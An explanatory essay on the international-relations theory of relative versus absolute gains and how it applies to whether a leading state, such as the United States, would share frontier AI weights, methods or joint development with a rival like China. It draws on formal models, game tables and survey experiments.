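# Relative gains and the sharing of frontier AI between rival states

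## What sharing frontier AI with a rival means, and the two theories of gains

In international relations, the study of how states deal with one another, the concept of "relative gains" describes why a state might refuse a deal that would benefit it if the deal would benefit a rival more. Political scientists developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s with trade, alliances and weapons in mind. It is now relevant to artificial intelligence because the United States and China both treat AI as a source of national power, and because the leading country could give its best systems to the other at almost no direct cost.

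On 26 September 2026, after a three-day summit in Washington with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, President Donald Trump told reporters why he would not do anything of the sort. "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," he said, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI*. He added: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Three days later he ruled out a joint venture on the ground that China would "immediately gain access to things that we know that they don't know", in the words that MyJoyOnline's *Trump rules out joint US-China venture to develop AI* recorded. (The two governments did agree to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), so he was not refusing all contact.)

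In these remarks Trump pointed to the lead. He did not accuse China of planning to break an agreement or claim that the United States would get nothing out of one. His position is very close to the refusal that the theory of relative gains describes, but the remarks don't confirm the theory. He was speaking to reporters and to an audience in Washington, not answering a specific offer, so nobody can tell from the remarks whether a deal that benefited both countries was available. Trump also had a commercial reason. He said on 29 September that working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors, according to a Reuters report that KSL published as *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. A government that protects its companies' sales may care only about its own income.

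### What a leader could hand over

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Companies train one by running enormous quantities of text and other data through a program while computers adjust the program's billions of internal numbers to improve its answers. The finished numbers are called the model weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model without further help or permission from the company that trained it.

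Running a model also takes computing power, usually called inference compute to distinguish it from the computing power used in training. One server with eight high-end chips can hold a fairly large model and serve a modest number of users, but a country that wants millions of copies working on its science, industry and administration needs data centres full of chips. How much a rival would gain from being given the weights therefore depends on how many chips it already has or can buy.

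The leader is the state with the more capable AI, and the follower is the rival behind it. The capability gap is the distance between their best models, which analysts usually express in months. In capability sharing, one state deliberately gives another a frontier model or the means to build one. Sharing could take several forms, which differ in how long what is shared stays valuable.

The simplest form of sharing is a copy of the weights. The follower gets the leader's present model and can adapt it with further training, but it does not learn how to build the next one, and the copy falls behind as newer models appear. If the leader instead shares its training methods, explaining how it selects data, which designs failed and how it turns a raw model into a useful one, the follower gets no model it can run immediately. It still needs time, engineers and a lot of computing power, but it can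 use what it has learned in every model it trains afterwards. A jointly built model, the aim of proposals for a joint laboratory, transfers some of both, since engineers who work side by side almost inevitably learn from one another. Trump's complaint about "things that we know that they don't know" fits methods and joint work better than it fits weights.

Selling access over the internet does not count as capability sharing in this sense. The model runs on the supplier's computers, so the weights never leave the supplier, who can cut the customer off at any time. This distinction helps explain American policy, because a government can want the whole world to use its models without wanting a rival to own one. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, who described the American goal as "maximizing tokens inferenced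 by American models running on American hardware all over the world". Tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, so the goal is maximum use. According to the paper, the administration believes this will preserve its leverage over increasingly powerful AI.

Unlike most strategic goods, weights cost almost nothing to copy. In 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained a model with 671 billion weights. The main training run took a little under two months on 2,048 specialised chips. The resulting file is roughly 700 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and anyone with a fast connection can copy it within hours. Today's frontier models may well be larger, though their makers rarely publish the figure, but a model ten times the size would still be far easier to copy than to train.

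Economists call a good non-rival when one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. The term has nothing to do with rivalry between states. Recipes are non-rival, and so are AI models. A state that gives away a model loses its lead but still has a model as capable as before, whereas giving away forty fighter aircraft would leave it with forty fewer to fly.

This makes AI an unusually clean case for the theory, because a state that gives a model away still has it, and so the ordinary reason for not giving things away mostly doesn't apply. But the leader could still lose something by sharing. A lead earns money while it lasts, because customers pay more for a model that nobody else can offer, and a gift to the follower would create a competitor overnight. A follower with its own copy could also search it for weaknesses and use them against banks or ministries that run the same model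 in the leader's country. The leader would mind both losses even if it cared nothing about its rival's position, so anyone explaining a refusal to share has to account for them before attributing it only to the leader's wish to stay ahead.

### Absolute and relative gains

A state's absolute gain from a deal is how much better off it is than it would be without the deal. Its relative gain is its absolute gain minus its partner's.

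Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader's total capabilities stand at 100 and the follower's at 60. The leader shares its model's weights in return for payment and some of the follower's research. It also benefits from what the follower's scientists do with the model (a drug discovered in Shanghai also cures patients in Chicago). The leader rises to 110 and the follower to 90. Both are better off, with absolute gains of 10 for the leader and 30 for the follower. The leader's relative gain is 10 minus 30, or minus 20, which equals the change in its margin over the follower, from 40 to 20.

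A government that cares only about its absolute gain accepts this deal, while one that cares only about the margin refuses it and would still refuse if its own gain rose to 29. Most governments presumably fall somewhere in between, and much of the later argument is about where they fall.

Only the leader's choice shows whether a state cares about its rank, because in the example above the follower gains by either measure. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by any single country" and objected to the "overstretching" of national security, according to *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026), a report carried by PBS. A Chinese government that cared intensely about its rank would call for openness as readily as one that did not care at all, so these remarks don't show which motive it has, even though they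 sound like the opposite of Trump's view.

### Waltz, Keohane and Grieco

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the concern about relative gains its standard form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding text of neorealism. Neorealism holds that states under anarchy, which here means the absence of a common government rather than chaos, must guard their power relative to others. The political scientist John Mearsheimer, himself a realist, explains in *Reckless States and Realism* (2009) that Waltz assumed states are the key actors in an anarchic system and their primary motive is to survive. From this Waltz deduced that states will care a great deal about their place in the balance of power and will try to stay somewhat stronger than their potential rivals.

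Waltz wrote that states that feel insecure must ask "Who will gain more?" and not only whether both will gain. If two states divide a benefit two to one, for example, the state with the larger share might use it to damage or destroy the other. Even large absolute gains on both sides will not bring them to cooperate, he argued in a passage that The Open University reproduces in its teaching material, "so long as each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities". People who cite Waltz for the view that states always put rank first tend to leave out that condition. His argument gives a state little reason to refuse a deal if it has little reason to fear what its partner will do with the extra capability.

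Waltz named dependence as a second obstacle, because states also avoid deals that would leave them relying on others. In AI, this applies mostly to the follower. China might decline American models served from American data centres because Washington could switch them off, but it would have less reason to decline the weights.

Robert Keohane, another American political scientist, made the case for cooperation in *After Hegemony* (1984). The United States had built much of the international economic order after 1945. By the 1970s it no longer dominated the world economy as it once had, yet states still cooperated a good deal on trade and money. To explain this, Keohane kept the assumption of self-interested states under anarchy and argued that they create institutions because institutions are useful to them.

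The difficulty, as he saw it, resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory. Two states both do better if both keep an agreement than if both break it, but each does best of all if it cheats while the other complies. Each expects the other to cheat, and so neither cooperates. Keohane argued that institutions can change this calculation without any world police. They set out what counts as a violation and gather information on who complies, and they bring the same governments back to the table year after year, so that a cheat in one round pays for it in later ones. They also make each further agreement cheaper to negotiate. The theory that grew out of this work is neoliberal institutionalism, which holds that states under anarchy mainly seek absolute gains and can cooperate when institutions deter cheating. ("Neoliberal" here has no connection with free-market economics.)

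Keohane's argument has two limits when applied to AI. He assumed that a state's satisfaction depends only on its own results, which excludes relative gains from the start. He also wrote about cooperation among the advanced market economies, most of which were American allies, so we can learn rather little from his evidence about how a leading state treats its main rival.

Sharing weights would also make the mechanisms he relies on less effective. A government can withdraw a trade concession if the other side cheats, but no one can recall a copied file, and an outsider would have trouble seeing whether the recipient had used it for a forbidden purpose. The leader's one remaining sanction would be to withhold the next model, which might be an effective threat because frontier models become outdated so quickly. It would be much less effective if the leader had shared its training methods, since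 the follower could then build the next model itself.

Joseph Grieco replied for the realists in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), which Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, counted among the field's most cited articles of recent years. Grieco argued that the neoliberals had accepted the premise of anarchy but misunderstood its effects, treating it as a problem of broken promises. For a realist, the lack of a common government also means that nobody will protect a state from a partner that has grown stronger, even if that partner kept every promise. Inspections that caught every violation would therefore remove the fear of cheating, but the gains a partner made without cheating would still be an obstacle to cooperation.

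Grieco described states as "defensive positionalists", which want above all to avoid losing ground rather than to dominate. In a later passage that The Open University also quotes, he called them "acutely sensitive to any erosion of their relative capabilities", and he expressed the degree of that sensitivity in a formula. Trump's language goes somewhat further. In mid-September 2026 he said he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to an Associated Press report that WSVN ran as *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. A government that expects the winner to take everything would refuse to share, but so would one that merely wants to hold its place, so an observer cannot tell from a refusal alone which kind of government made it.

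Grieco also argued that states worried about unequal gains may prefer arrangements they can easily leave. Keohane's reasoning instead supports long-lasting arrangements, because a state that cheats has more to lose in them. Transferring model weights fits neither preference well, because the leader cannot undo the transfer and it creates no lasting relationship unless the leader promises further models.

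The two camps agree on more than the tone of their debate suggests. Both treat states as the main actors and assume that they pursue their own interests reasonably intelligently. Both accept that states sometimes cooperate, that the lack of any authority above them makes this harder, and that fear of cheating is an important reason why. They disagree about whether a partner's gain counts as a loss for a state even when the partner hasn't cheated.

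In principle, one could observe the difference between the two theories. Suppose inspectors could guarantee that China would keep every term of an agreement to share models. Keohane would then expect a deal that benefited both sides to go through, because the main obstacle would be gone. Grieco would expect that the United States might still refuse, though a different division of the gains could change its mind if it kept the American lead closer to its original size. No government has run this experiment with a frontier model, so the evidence has to come from older cases in which the side that was ahead considered sharing something valuable with a competitor, and from the conditions under which theorists expect the worry about rank to grow or fade.

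Does a leading state refuse to share its AI because sharing would narrow its lead, or would lost sales and fear of cheating stop it anyway? If the narrower lead does matter, when does the state mind it less?

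## How concern about a rival's gain turns a profitable transfer into a refusal

Keohane and Grieco would expect different outcomes from the same deal only if the leading state minds its rival's gain enough to give up its own. Grieco put "enough" into a formula, which Lieshout later rewrote slightly and criticised at length:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain from the deal and W is its partner's. U, the state's utility, is the deal's value to the state after accounting for its partner's gain. Grieco called k a coefficient of sensitivity to gaps in payoffs. If the partner gains more, U falls below V by k for every unit of the gap, and if the state gains more, U rises above V. Grieco thought that k stays above zero even between allies. When k is zero, the formula reduces to U = V, which describes Keohane's state, concerned only with its own gain.

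Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, treated the same concern as a weighted average. A state gives weight r to its relative gain, V − W, and the remaining weight, 1 − r, to its absolute gain, V:

U = (1 − r)V + r(V − W) = V − rW

Grieco's and Snidal's versions lead a state to the same choices whenever r = k/(1 + k). Multiplying out Grieco's gives (1 + k)V − kW, and dividing that by 1 + k gives V − [k/(1 + k)]W. Because 1 + k is positive, dividing by it changes the scale on which a state scores its deals but never turns a good deal into a bad one. A k of 1 corresponds to an r of 0.5, and a k of 4 to an r of 0.8. However large k becomes, r stays below 1. Snidal's version is easier to read because r is the amount a state subtracts for each unit its partner gains.

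Suppose, with invented numbers, that a transfer of model weights is worth 4 to the leader, net of lost sales and new security risks, and 10 to the follower. The leader's utility is then 4 − 10r, where r is the weight it gives to the follower's gain. A leader that ignores that gain has a utility of 4 and accepts the deal. At r = 0.2 its utility falls to 2, and it still accepts. At r = 0.4 its utility is zero and it is indifferent. Above 0.4 it refuses, although the transfer would still have made its companies, scientists and treasury better off by 4.

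The follower still gains from the deal if it applies the same weight, because its utility is 10 − 4r, which is positive for every r up to 1. The two utilities add up to 14(1 − r), so the total benefit the governments see in the deal shrinks steadily as they care more about rank. At r = 1, the leader's utility is −6 and the follower's is 6, so the total is zero. Making the gains ten times larger wouldn't change that total, because at this weight any deal is zero-sum, and one side's utility can rise only if the other's falls by the same amount.

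The leader accepts only if V divided by W is greater than r, so the decision depends on the ratio of the two gains, not their size. In the earlier example, where the leader gained 10 and the follower 30, the leader would refuse once r exceeded one third. Some experimental evidence supports paying attention to ratios. *Behavioural Decision Theory and the Gains Debate in International Politics* (Mulford and Berejikian, 2002) reports two prisoner's dilemma experiments in which the ratios between payoffs affected cooperation as much as the absolute differences did.

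### What the formula gets wrong, or seems to

Lieshout noticed that Grieco's formula allows some deals that Grieco's prose rules out. Grieco wrote that a state will decline an arrangement if it believes its partner is achieving relatively greater gains. But suppose a state expects 25 from a deal and its partner 60, and k is 0.7. The formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so the state accepts the deal even though its partner gains more than twice as much. Lieshout concluded that the formula could not adequately describe what realists believe.

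Grieco's sentence and his formula do contradict each other, but it seems better to correct the sentence. Taken literally, it describes a state with an r of 1, which would refuse even a very large gain if its partner gained a dollar more than it did. The state in Lieshout's example has an r of about 0.41 and would still accept many deals. It also behaves as realists expect, since it would refuse the same gain of 25 if its partner's gain rose from 60 to 62.

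Lieshout also complained that Grieco never made clear what baseline the gains are measured from. A state that faces destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. This appears to contradict Grieco's rule, but the difficulty goes away if both gains are measured against having no deal, because V then includes the state's own survival and is enormous. The choice of baseline could also completely change the answer for AI. If the follower would build an equally good model by itself within a year, the transfer gives it at most a year's use, so W is much smaller than the model's full value.

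The formula applies to losses as well as gains, so a state with a high enough r should be willing to hurt itself in order to hurt its rival more. A measure that reduces the leader's payoff by 2 and the follower's by 10 has a utility of −2 + 10r for the leader, which is positive once r exceeds 0.2. People sometimes attribute this logic to trade wars and export bans. The same arithmetic produces the refusal to share, so anyone who accepts the formula as a description of governments has to accept both results.

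None of this gives a value for the weight r or explains why it should be high for one pair of states and low for another. The political scientist Robert Powell objected that a theory should explain the weight instead of assuming it. An analyst who infers a high r from a government's refusal, and then uses that r to explain the refusal, is reasoning in a circle.

### Snidal's result for two states

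In the illustration, the follower only has to say yes. In most agreements, both sides have to do something, such as cut a tariff or admit inspectors, and each can cheat. Snidal asked how a concern for rank changes such situations. He found that with two states it impedes cooperation and gives a good reason to treat international anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma. But he also found that it matters much less if the situation was not already a prisoner's dilemma when the states counted only their absolute gains.

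A few simple games show how both findings can be true. The payoffs below are invented. Each is what one state gets before it subtracts anything for its rival's gain. The games are symmetrical, so the other state has the same payoffs.

| Game | Both cooperate | Cheat while the other cooperates | Both cheat | Cooperate while the other cheats | Weight at which it becomes a prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
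| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Already one at r = 0 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | r above 1/3 |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | r above 1/3 |
| Harmony | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Never |

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to do so, so all they need is reassurance. If both hunters have an r of 0.5, each subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own. Cooperation is then worth 4 minus half of 4, or 2, while deserting a partner who keeps hunting the stag is worth 3 minus half of 1, or 2.5. Desertion is now better whatever the other hunter does, and reassurance no longer helps because each would desert even a partner it trusted completely.

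In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Concern about rank changes this game for a different reason. Each driver would ordinarily rather swerve than crash, but a driver who cares enough about rank would rather both crash than swerve alone. If both drivers care that much, neither swerves.

Below one third, though, concern for rank doesn't change the best move in either game. This fits Snidal's finding that such concern matters much less outside the prisoner's dilemma. In harmony it never changes the best move, because each state does better by cooperating whatever the other does, and the rival gains too little from this to outweigh that benefit.

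Any increase in r worsens the prisoner's dilemma itself and makes Keohane's remedy of repeated meetings less effective. Suppose each state stops cooperating for good once the other cheats. With the payoffs in the table, cooperation can then last if each state values the next round at least (1 + 2r)/(2 + r) times as much as the present one. That fraction is one half when r is zero and three quarters when r is 0.4. At r = 1, the next round would have to count for as much as the present one, which is impossible for a government that discounts the future at all. Institutions still help when r is between 0 and 1, but governments must be more patient as r rises.

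Agreements on coordination problems can survive much more concern about a rival's gain. Suppose two governments are choosing a common technical standard. The one whose standard is adopted gains 4, the other gains 3, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The government that gives way values the agreement at 3 − 4r, so it accepts as long as r is below 0.75. A leader with an r of 0.5 would accept the other side's standard but refuse to hand over its model. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 may have a similar structure, since both can use it and neither gains much advantage from it. If so, Trump could agree to it and still refuse to "integrate" without contradicting himself.

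Grieco was not persuaded. In a joint exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), he complained that Snidal had chosen assumptions that let him avoid the realist arguments. Snidal replied with a further proof that did not depend on the disputed assumptions, but it supported his separate finding that concern about relative gains weakens as the number of states grows.

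### Why a one-way gift is a hard case

In all the games in the table, two states that cooperate gain equally. An equal gain is worth V(1 − r) to each of them, which is positive for any weight r below 1, so concern for rank never makes the agreement itself unattractive, though it does make cheating more tempting. A gift from the leader is different because the gains are unequal even if neither state cheats.

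The two states' gains from a transfer are likely to be very unequal. The leader already has the model, so it can gain only indirectly, through payment, research results or cheaper goods. The follower gets the capability itself. In the illustration, the two gains add up to 14, and the leader refuses at any weight above 0.4. If the two states instead swapped discoveries of similar value and each gained 7, the total would be the same, but both would accept even at a weight of 0.9.

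A swap also gives each side something to hold back. The leader can hand over one technique, wait for one from the follower and then hand over the next. In a pure gift the follower gives nothing in return, so the leader can only make each step depend on the follower's good behaviour by spreading the gift over several models.

A leader with an r of 0.45 and a leader with an r of 1 both turn down the 4-and-10 transfer. The first would accept the swap of 7 for 7, but the second would see no point in it. An American refusal of a balanced exchange like that would therefore be much stronger evidence that Trump's government cares about little except the gap than his remarks are.

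### Evidence from trade policy

Grieco looked for evidence of this weight in how governments behaved. In *Cooperation among Nations*, first published in 1990, Grieco (2018) studied the codes on non-tariff barriers that came out of the Tokyo Round of trade negotiations, which ended in 1979. The codes are rules on matters such as product standards and government purchasing, which can keep foreign goods out as effectively as a tariff. He followed them from 1980 to 1987, with the United States and the European Community as the main parties, and examined whether governments complied, how they settled disputes and how they fared when they tried to write further rules. He judged that realism explained this record better than neoliberal institutionalism did.

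The codes were a sensible test case because they came out of one negotiation and involved largely the same governments in the same years. Those governments met often and could watch one another fairly closely. Keohane's conditions for cooperation were reasonably well satisfied for all the codes, so where a code still ran into trouble, something else had to be the cause. The governments were also mostly allies, so if Europeans worried about American gains in customs procedures, Americans would presumably worry much more about Chinese gains in AI.

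But r can't be estimated from the codes, and a government may resist a trade rule for reasons unrelated to rank. Opening public contracts to foreign bidders hurts domestic firms, which lobby against it. A ministry that gives in to them behaves much like one that fears a stronger partner, and may well describe its motives in the same patriotic language. To separate the two, a historian would need cases in which domestic industry wanted the deal and the government refused anyway because of what the partner would gain.

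A broader pattern in trade points the same way as Grieco's study. According to Yeung and Quek's *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (2022), Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield found in 1993 that free trade was more common within military alliances than across them. This would happen if governments gave more weight to a possible enemy's gains than to a friend's, but it would also happen if they formed alliances with countries they already liked doing business with.

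### Experiments on citizens and students

Unlike a historian, an experimenter can change the partner's gain while holding everything else constant, but most of the earlier experiments also changed other things.

Rousseau (2002), in *Motivations for Choice*, asked students at four American universities, and separately members of the public in Virginia, about a trade agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to another country, chosen at random from Russia, China, Japan and Canada. Respondents were more likely to support the agreement if the partner was Russia or Canada than if it was China or Japan. Fear of attack can't easily explain why they minded Japan's gain more than Russia's, since Japan was an American ally and Russia had until recently been the main military adversary. Economic rivalry seems a likelier reason, though they may have had others.

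Yeung and Quek point out that Rousseau varied who gained but not how much, so his trade question could not isolate the effect of an unequal division. Richard Herrmann, Philip Tetlock and Matthew Diascro had varied both in an experiment published in 2001. They wrote twelve sets of scenarios in which the partner was an ally or an enemy, rich or poor, and the United States did relatively better or worse. In Yeung and Quek's summary, a sizeable share of the Americans surveyed behaved as "intuitive neorealists". These respondents most favoured trade restrictions when the United States did worse than a country that was both wealthy and hostile.

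In contrast, Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim found in a 2017 study of a national sample of Americans that, on average, people supported a trade policy as long as it was good for American jobs, regardless of its effect on the partner country. The study held the number of jobs the policy would create in the United States constant and varied the effect on the partner's jobs from gains to losses. People who like social hierarchies, or who think that one country's jobs come at another's expense, were more opposed to a policy if it also helped the partner. These people tended to be Republicans.

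The average American therefore appears to have an r of zero, and a minority appears to have a positive one. Yeung and Quek suspected that the average was misleading because two opposing reactions could cancel out. When the partner loses jobs, a respondent may welcome the wider American lead but also dislike causing the harm.

Their own experiment was designed to separate the two. In August 2018, early in the trade war between the United States and China, they surveyed 1,733 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some respondents read that a proposal to remove limits on imports from either China or an unnamed "Country X" would benefit the citizens of both countries. Half of them also read that the foreigners would gain significantly more than Americans. Everyone then rated the proposal from 0 (strong opposition) to 6 (strong support).

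The extra sentence lowered average support from 4.40 to 3.69 when the partner was China, a drop far too large to be due to chance. When the partner was Country X, support fell from 4.89 to 4.59, which chance could more plausibly explain (p = 0.08). People minded the partner gaining more, even though the sentence didn't reduce what Americans would gain.

Respondents minded China's larger gain less than Grieco's prose would suggest. The middle of the scale is 3, so even during a trade war with China, the average respondent still leaned towards a deal from which China would gain significantly more. A population with r at or near 1 would have rejected it outright. Yeung and Quek gave no figures for the two gains, so r can't be calculated from their results, but for most people it appears to lie in the lower or middle part of the range. It also seems to vary a lot from person to person. For China,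 the extra sentence made the answers more spread out as well as lower on average, which suggests that some respondents reacted strongly and others hardly at all. Republicans, people with hawkish views and nationalists (identified by asking whether people should support their country even when it is wrong) reacted particularly strongly to China's larger gain.

It is less certain than it looks that naming China raises the weight given to a rival's gain. The drop for China was 0.42 points larger than the drop for Country X, but based on the published figures, this difference is about 1.6 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of roughly 2. The pattern among nationalists makes the effect more believable.

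People may also object to an unequal deal because it seems unfair. In a 2021 experiment, Ryan Brutger and Brian Rathbun found that fairness shapes American views on trade, and they distinguished it from the fear that a partner will later use its gains for coercion. Yeung and Quek's extra sentence could prompt either reaction. Someone who objects to China gaining more from a deal might object to Canada gaining more too, without thinking about power. A stronger reaction to China than to Country X would suggest that rivalry matters in addition to fairness, but the figures are weakest for that comparison.

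### When the rival loses

The other half of the sample read about a proposal to impose import limits, which would benefit Americans and harm citizens of the other country. Some also read that the foreign losses would be significantly greater than the American gains. Under U = V − rW, with W now negative, these larger losses should have made the proposal more attractive. Support fell instead, from 3.39 to 2.82 for China and from 3.38 to 2.58 for Country X.

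Yeung and Quek attribute the fall to a reluctance to hurt other people, and respondents' written explanations support this. Some may also have feared that a badly hurt partner would retaliate, which was reasonable in August 2018. Either way, the formula doesn't describe ordinary people once the rival is losing something. Rousseau had similarly noticed that some people paid attention to relative gains when there were gains to share, but only to their own results when there were losses. He also found that some people aimed for equality, so no single formula would have described everyone.

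Refusing to share a model is the kind of choice where concern for rank does show up. If the leader withholds its weights, the follower is no worse off than before, and Yeung and Quek argue that turning down a mutually profitable policy does not feel like doing harm. Banning sales of chips that the follower already buys is closer to the import limits, because it takes something away. This evidence suggests that Americans might be more comfortable with withholding models than with export bans that visibly hurt Chinese citizens, but it concerns trade in ordinary goods, which is a rather distant guide to either.

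### From citizens to governments

The surveys don't show whether officials deciding whether to release a frontier model would give China's gain more or less weight than the public does. Survey respondents risk nothing by answering, have no intelligence briefings and will not be in office when the consequences arrive. Officials may give China's gain far more weight because they have advisers whose job is to think about war, or less because they also hear from exporters and tend to know how little a single deal will change.

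The link between public opinion and policy is clearest for elected politicians, who have reason to say what voters like to hear. Yeung and Quek give examples from both American parties, including Joe Biden's 2020 promise to "use those tariffs to win". If many voters dislike deals from which China gains more, a president will lose support by defending such deals, even if he doesn't care about rank himself. The resulting policy would resemble that of a government with a high r. But a president could decide to accept the loss of support, and he might also avoid it by negotiating quietly or by presenting the bargain as a victory.

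Some researchers have tried to study decision-makers more directly. *Fair is Fair* (2015), by Joshua Kertzer and Brian Rathbun, combines a laboratory bargaining experiment with archival research on British, French and German diplomacy between the world wars. Historical records can show whether diplomats reasoned as the laboratory subjects did, which another survey could not. Jonathan Renshon's *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015) is an experimental study of how political and military leaders exercise judgment when they are concerned about their relative status. Concern about status is related to concern about relative gains but differs from it, because a leader can dread looking second-best without expecting the leading country to attack.

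## Why the usability of force decides whether relative gains matter

Snidal's formula gives the amount a state subtracts for its rival's gain, but not the reason it subtracts anything. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) proposed that states care only about their absolute gains, but sometimes act as if they minded a rival's gain because of the constraints they face. The most important of these constraints is the cost of using force.

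Economists reason about firms in the same way. They assume that a monopolist and a shop on a crowded street both want profit, and explain the difference in their prices by the competition each faces. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025), an essay for students of international relations, uses this comparison to criticise the whole debate. Realists and neoliberals had each assumed a different preference, so observing what states do could not settle their disagreement. Powell gave all states the same preference and explained differences in their behaviour by their security environment.

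### Two periods

Powell's model has two states and two periods. In the first period the states can cooperate, and their choices determine how much each gains. In the second period either state can attack, and the one that gained more in the first is more likely to win. Each state therefore judges a first-period deal by what it expects to have at the end of the second.

If the losses from war are so large that neither state would start one, force has no effect on the second period. Each state then accepts any deal that benefits it, as Keohane expected. If the losses are small enough that a state could benefit from war, the state that gains less from a deal may face an attack or a threat that it could otherwise have ignored. It therefore refuses the deal, as Grieco expected, although its preferences are the same as in the first case.

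Keohane's remedy of repeated dealings also depends on how usable force is. A state that cheats can be punished in later rounds only if its victim survives. According to the essay, a prisoner's dilemma in which one player can eliminate the other is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

### A worked example

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the losses from fighting a war change the leader's decision. Like Powell's *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996), it treats war as a gamble in which the winner takes everything and both sides suffer losses from the fighting.

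Suppose the leader and the follower disagree over something worth 100, such as a stretch of territory, of which the leader holds 70 and the follower 30. The follower would have a 30 percent chance of winning a war, so attacking is worth 30 to it, minus the cost of the war. That is always less than the 30 it already has, so it leaves things as they are.

Now suppose the leader shares an AI model, and the follower's chance of winning rises to 40 percent. An attack is worth 40 minus the cost of war, which beats the 30 the follower gets by not attacking only if war costs less than 10. The follower is tempted if war costs 5, because attacking is then worth 35, but if war costs 20, attacking is worth only 20 and the follower keeps the peace, with a better model than it had before.

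The temptation need not lead to war. Powell found that bargaining in his model never breaks down if each state knows the other's payoffs, whatever the balance of power. If war would cost the follower 5, the leader can foresee the attack and offer the follower 35, as much as it could expect from fighting. The leader keeps 65, whereas war would leave it with an expected 60 minus its own costs. The follower's credible threat thus gains it 5. By bargaining hard, it might get up to 45 if war would also cost the leader 5, because the leader would fight rather than concede more.

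The leader must therefore compare its gain from the transfer with what it would concede. In the earlier illustration, a transfer was worth 4 to the leader and 10 to the follower, ignoring the possible use of force. The table uses those figures, in the same units as the disputed prize, and assumes that the leader concedes just enough to prevent an attack.

| Cost of war to the follower | Value of attacking after the transfer | Leader's concession | Leader's net gain from sharing | Weight r that would give the same result |
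|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 | −6 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 35 | 5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 34 | 4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 32 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 30 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

When war costs 5, the leader refuses to share, as if it subtracted half of the follower's gain from its own. At 8, the follower can still make a credible threat, but the leader shares anyway because it gains more than it concedes. At 20, the threat is no longer credible, so the leader no longer has this reason to refuse. The last column matches the earlier arithmetic only because the follower's direct gain and the rise in its chances are both 10. With other numbers, the weight the leader appears to give the follower's gain would still fall as the cost of war rose.

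This partly avoids circular reasoning about r. An analyst can try to estimate the cost of a war, and the effect of a transfer on its outcome, without looking at whether the leader refused. Both estimates would be rough, but evidence could show them to be wrong.

In Snidal's formula, every unit a rival gains lowers a state's payoff, but in the example a small transfer may not hurt the leader at all. If the loss from war is 5, a transfer that raises the follower's chances of winning from 30 to 34 percent doesn't hurt the leader, because the follower still wouldn't gain by attacking. A second transfer of the same size, from 34 to 38, does. A leader could therefore share several minor improvements safely and then find that the next one makes an attack worthwhile, when it can no longer take the earlier ones back.

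Whether a narrower lead is dangerous depends on how the follower's share of the benefits compares with its strength. Powell found that the probability of war is zero when each state's share is close to what it could expect from fighting, and that it generally rises as the gap between them grows. If the follower already held 40 of the prize, the transfer would only bring its strength into line with its share. If it held 20, it could demand more even before the transfer, because attacking would be worth 25 after losses of 5, and every further improvement would increase what it could demand. A leader therefore has more to fear from sharing with a rival that wants to change the status quo. Beijing's claim to Taiwan makes China look more like the follower with 20 than the one with 40.

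Some of the simplifications hide risks of war. Powell assumed that striking first brings no advantage. If surprise added another 5 points to the follower's chances, it would gain by attacking whenever its losses from fighting were below 15. He also found that war becomes possible once each state is unsure how willing the other is to fight, since the leader may then offer too little. The leader's expected loss from sharing would then include the chance of war as well as the concession.

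### Military costs short of war

A stronger rival can leave a state worse off even when an attack would not be worthwhile. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), Fearon models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms help a state deter or conquer, and they also affect how the two settle other disputes. The states can cooperate by limiting their arms, but if they cut below the level set by a "war constraint", one of them would do better by attacking.

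In this model, a state that spends heavily on arms to deter its rival gets less out of peace. That makes war more attractive to it by comparison, so its rival has to arm more as well. A leader that shares its AI might have to buy more ships and missiles to restore the old balance, and the follower might then buy more too. The leader's extra spending would be a cost of the transfer even if it never had to make a concession.

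*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) extends Fearon's model and argues, from the mathematics and from historical examples, that a greater advantage for the attacker can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions, so making attack easier need not make cooperation harder. The worked example gives a simple result partly because it changes the cost of war while keeping the states' spending on arms fixed.

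### Trade between future enemies

Governments seldom write down what they expect a war to cost, so researchers have mostly tested these ideas on trade. Joanne Gowa's book *Allies, Adversaries, and International Trade* argues that trade with an adversary "produces a security diseconomy". Trade lets a country use its workers and machines more efficiently, which frees some of them for military purposes even if the traded goods have no military use. A country that imports cheap grain can move farm workers into shipyards, and one that uses a foreign AI model to run its tax offices could similarly move clerks into military work.

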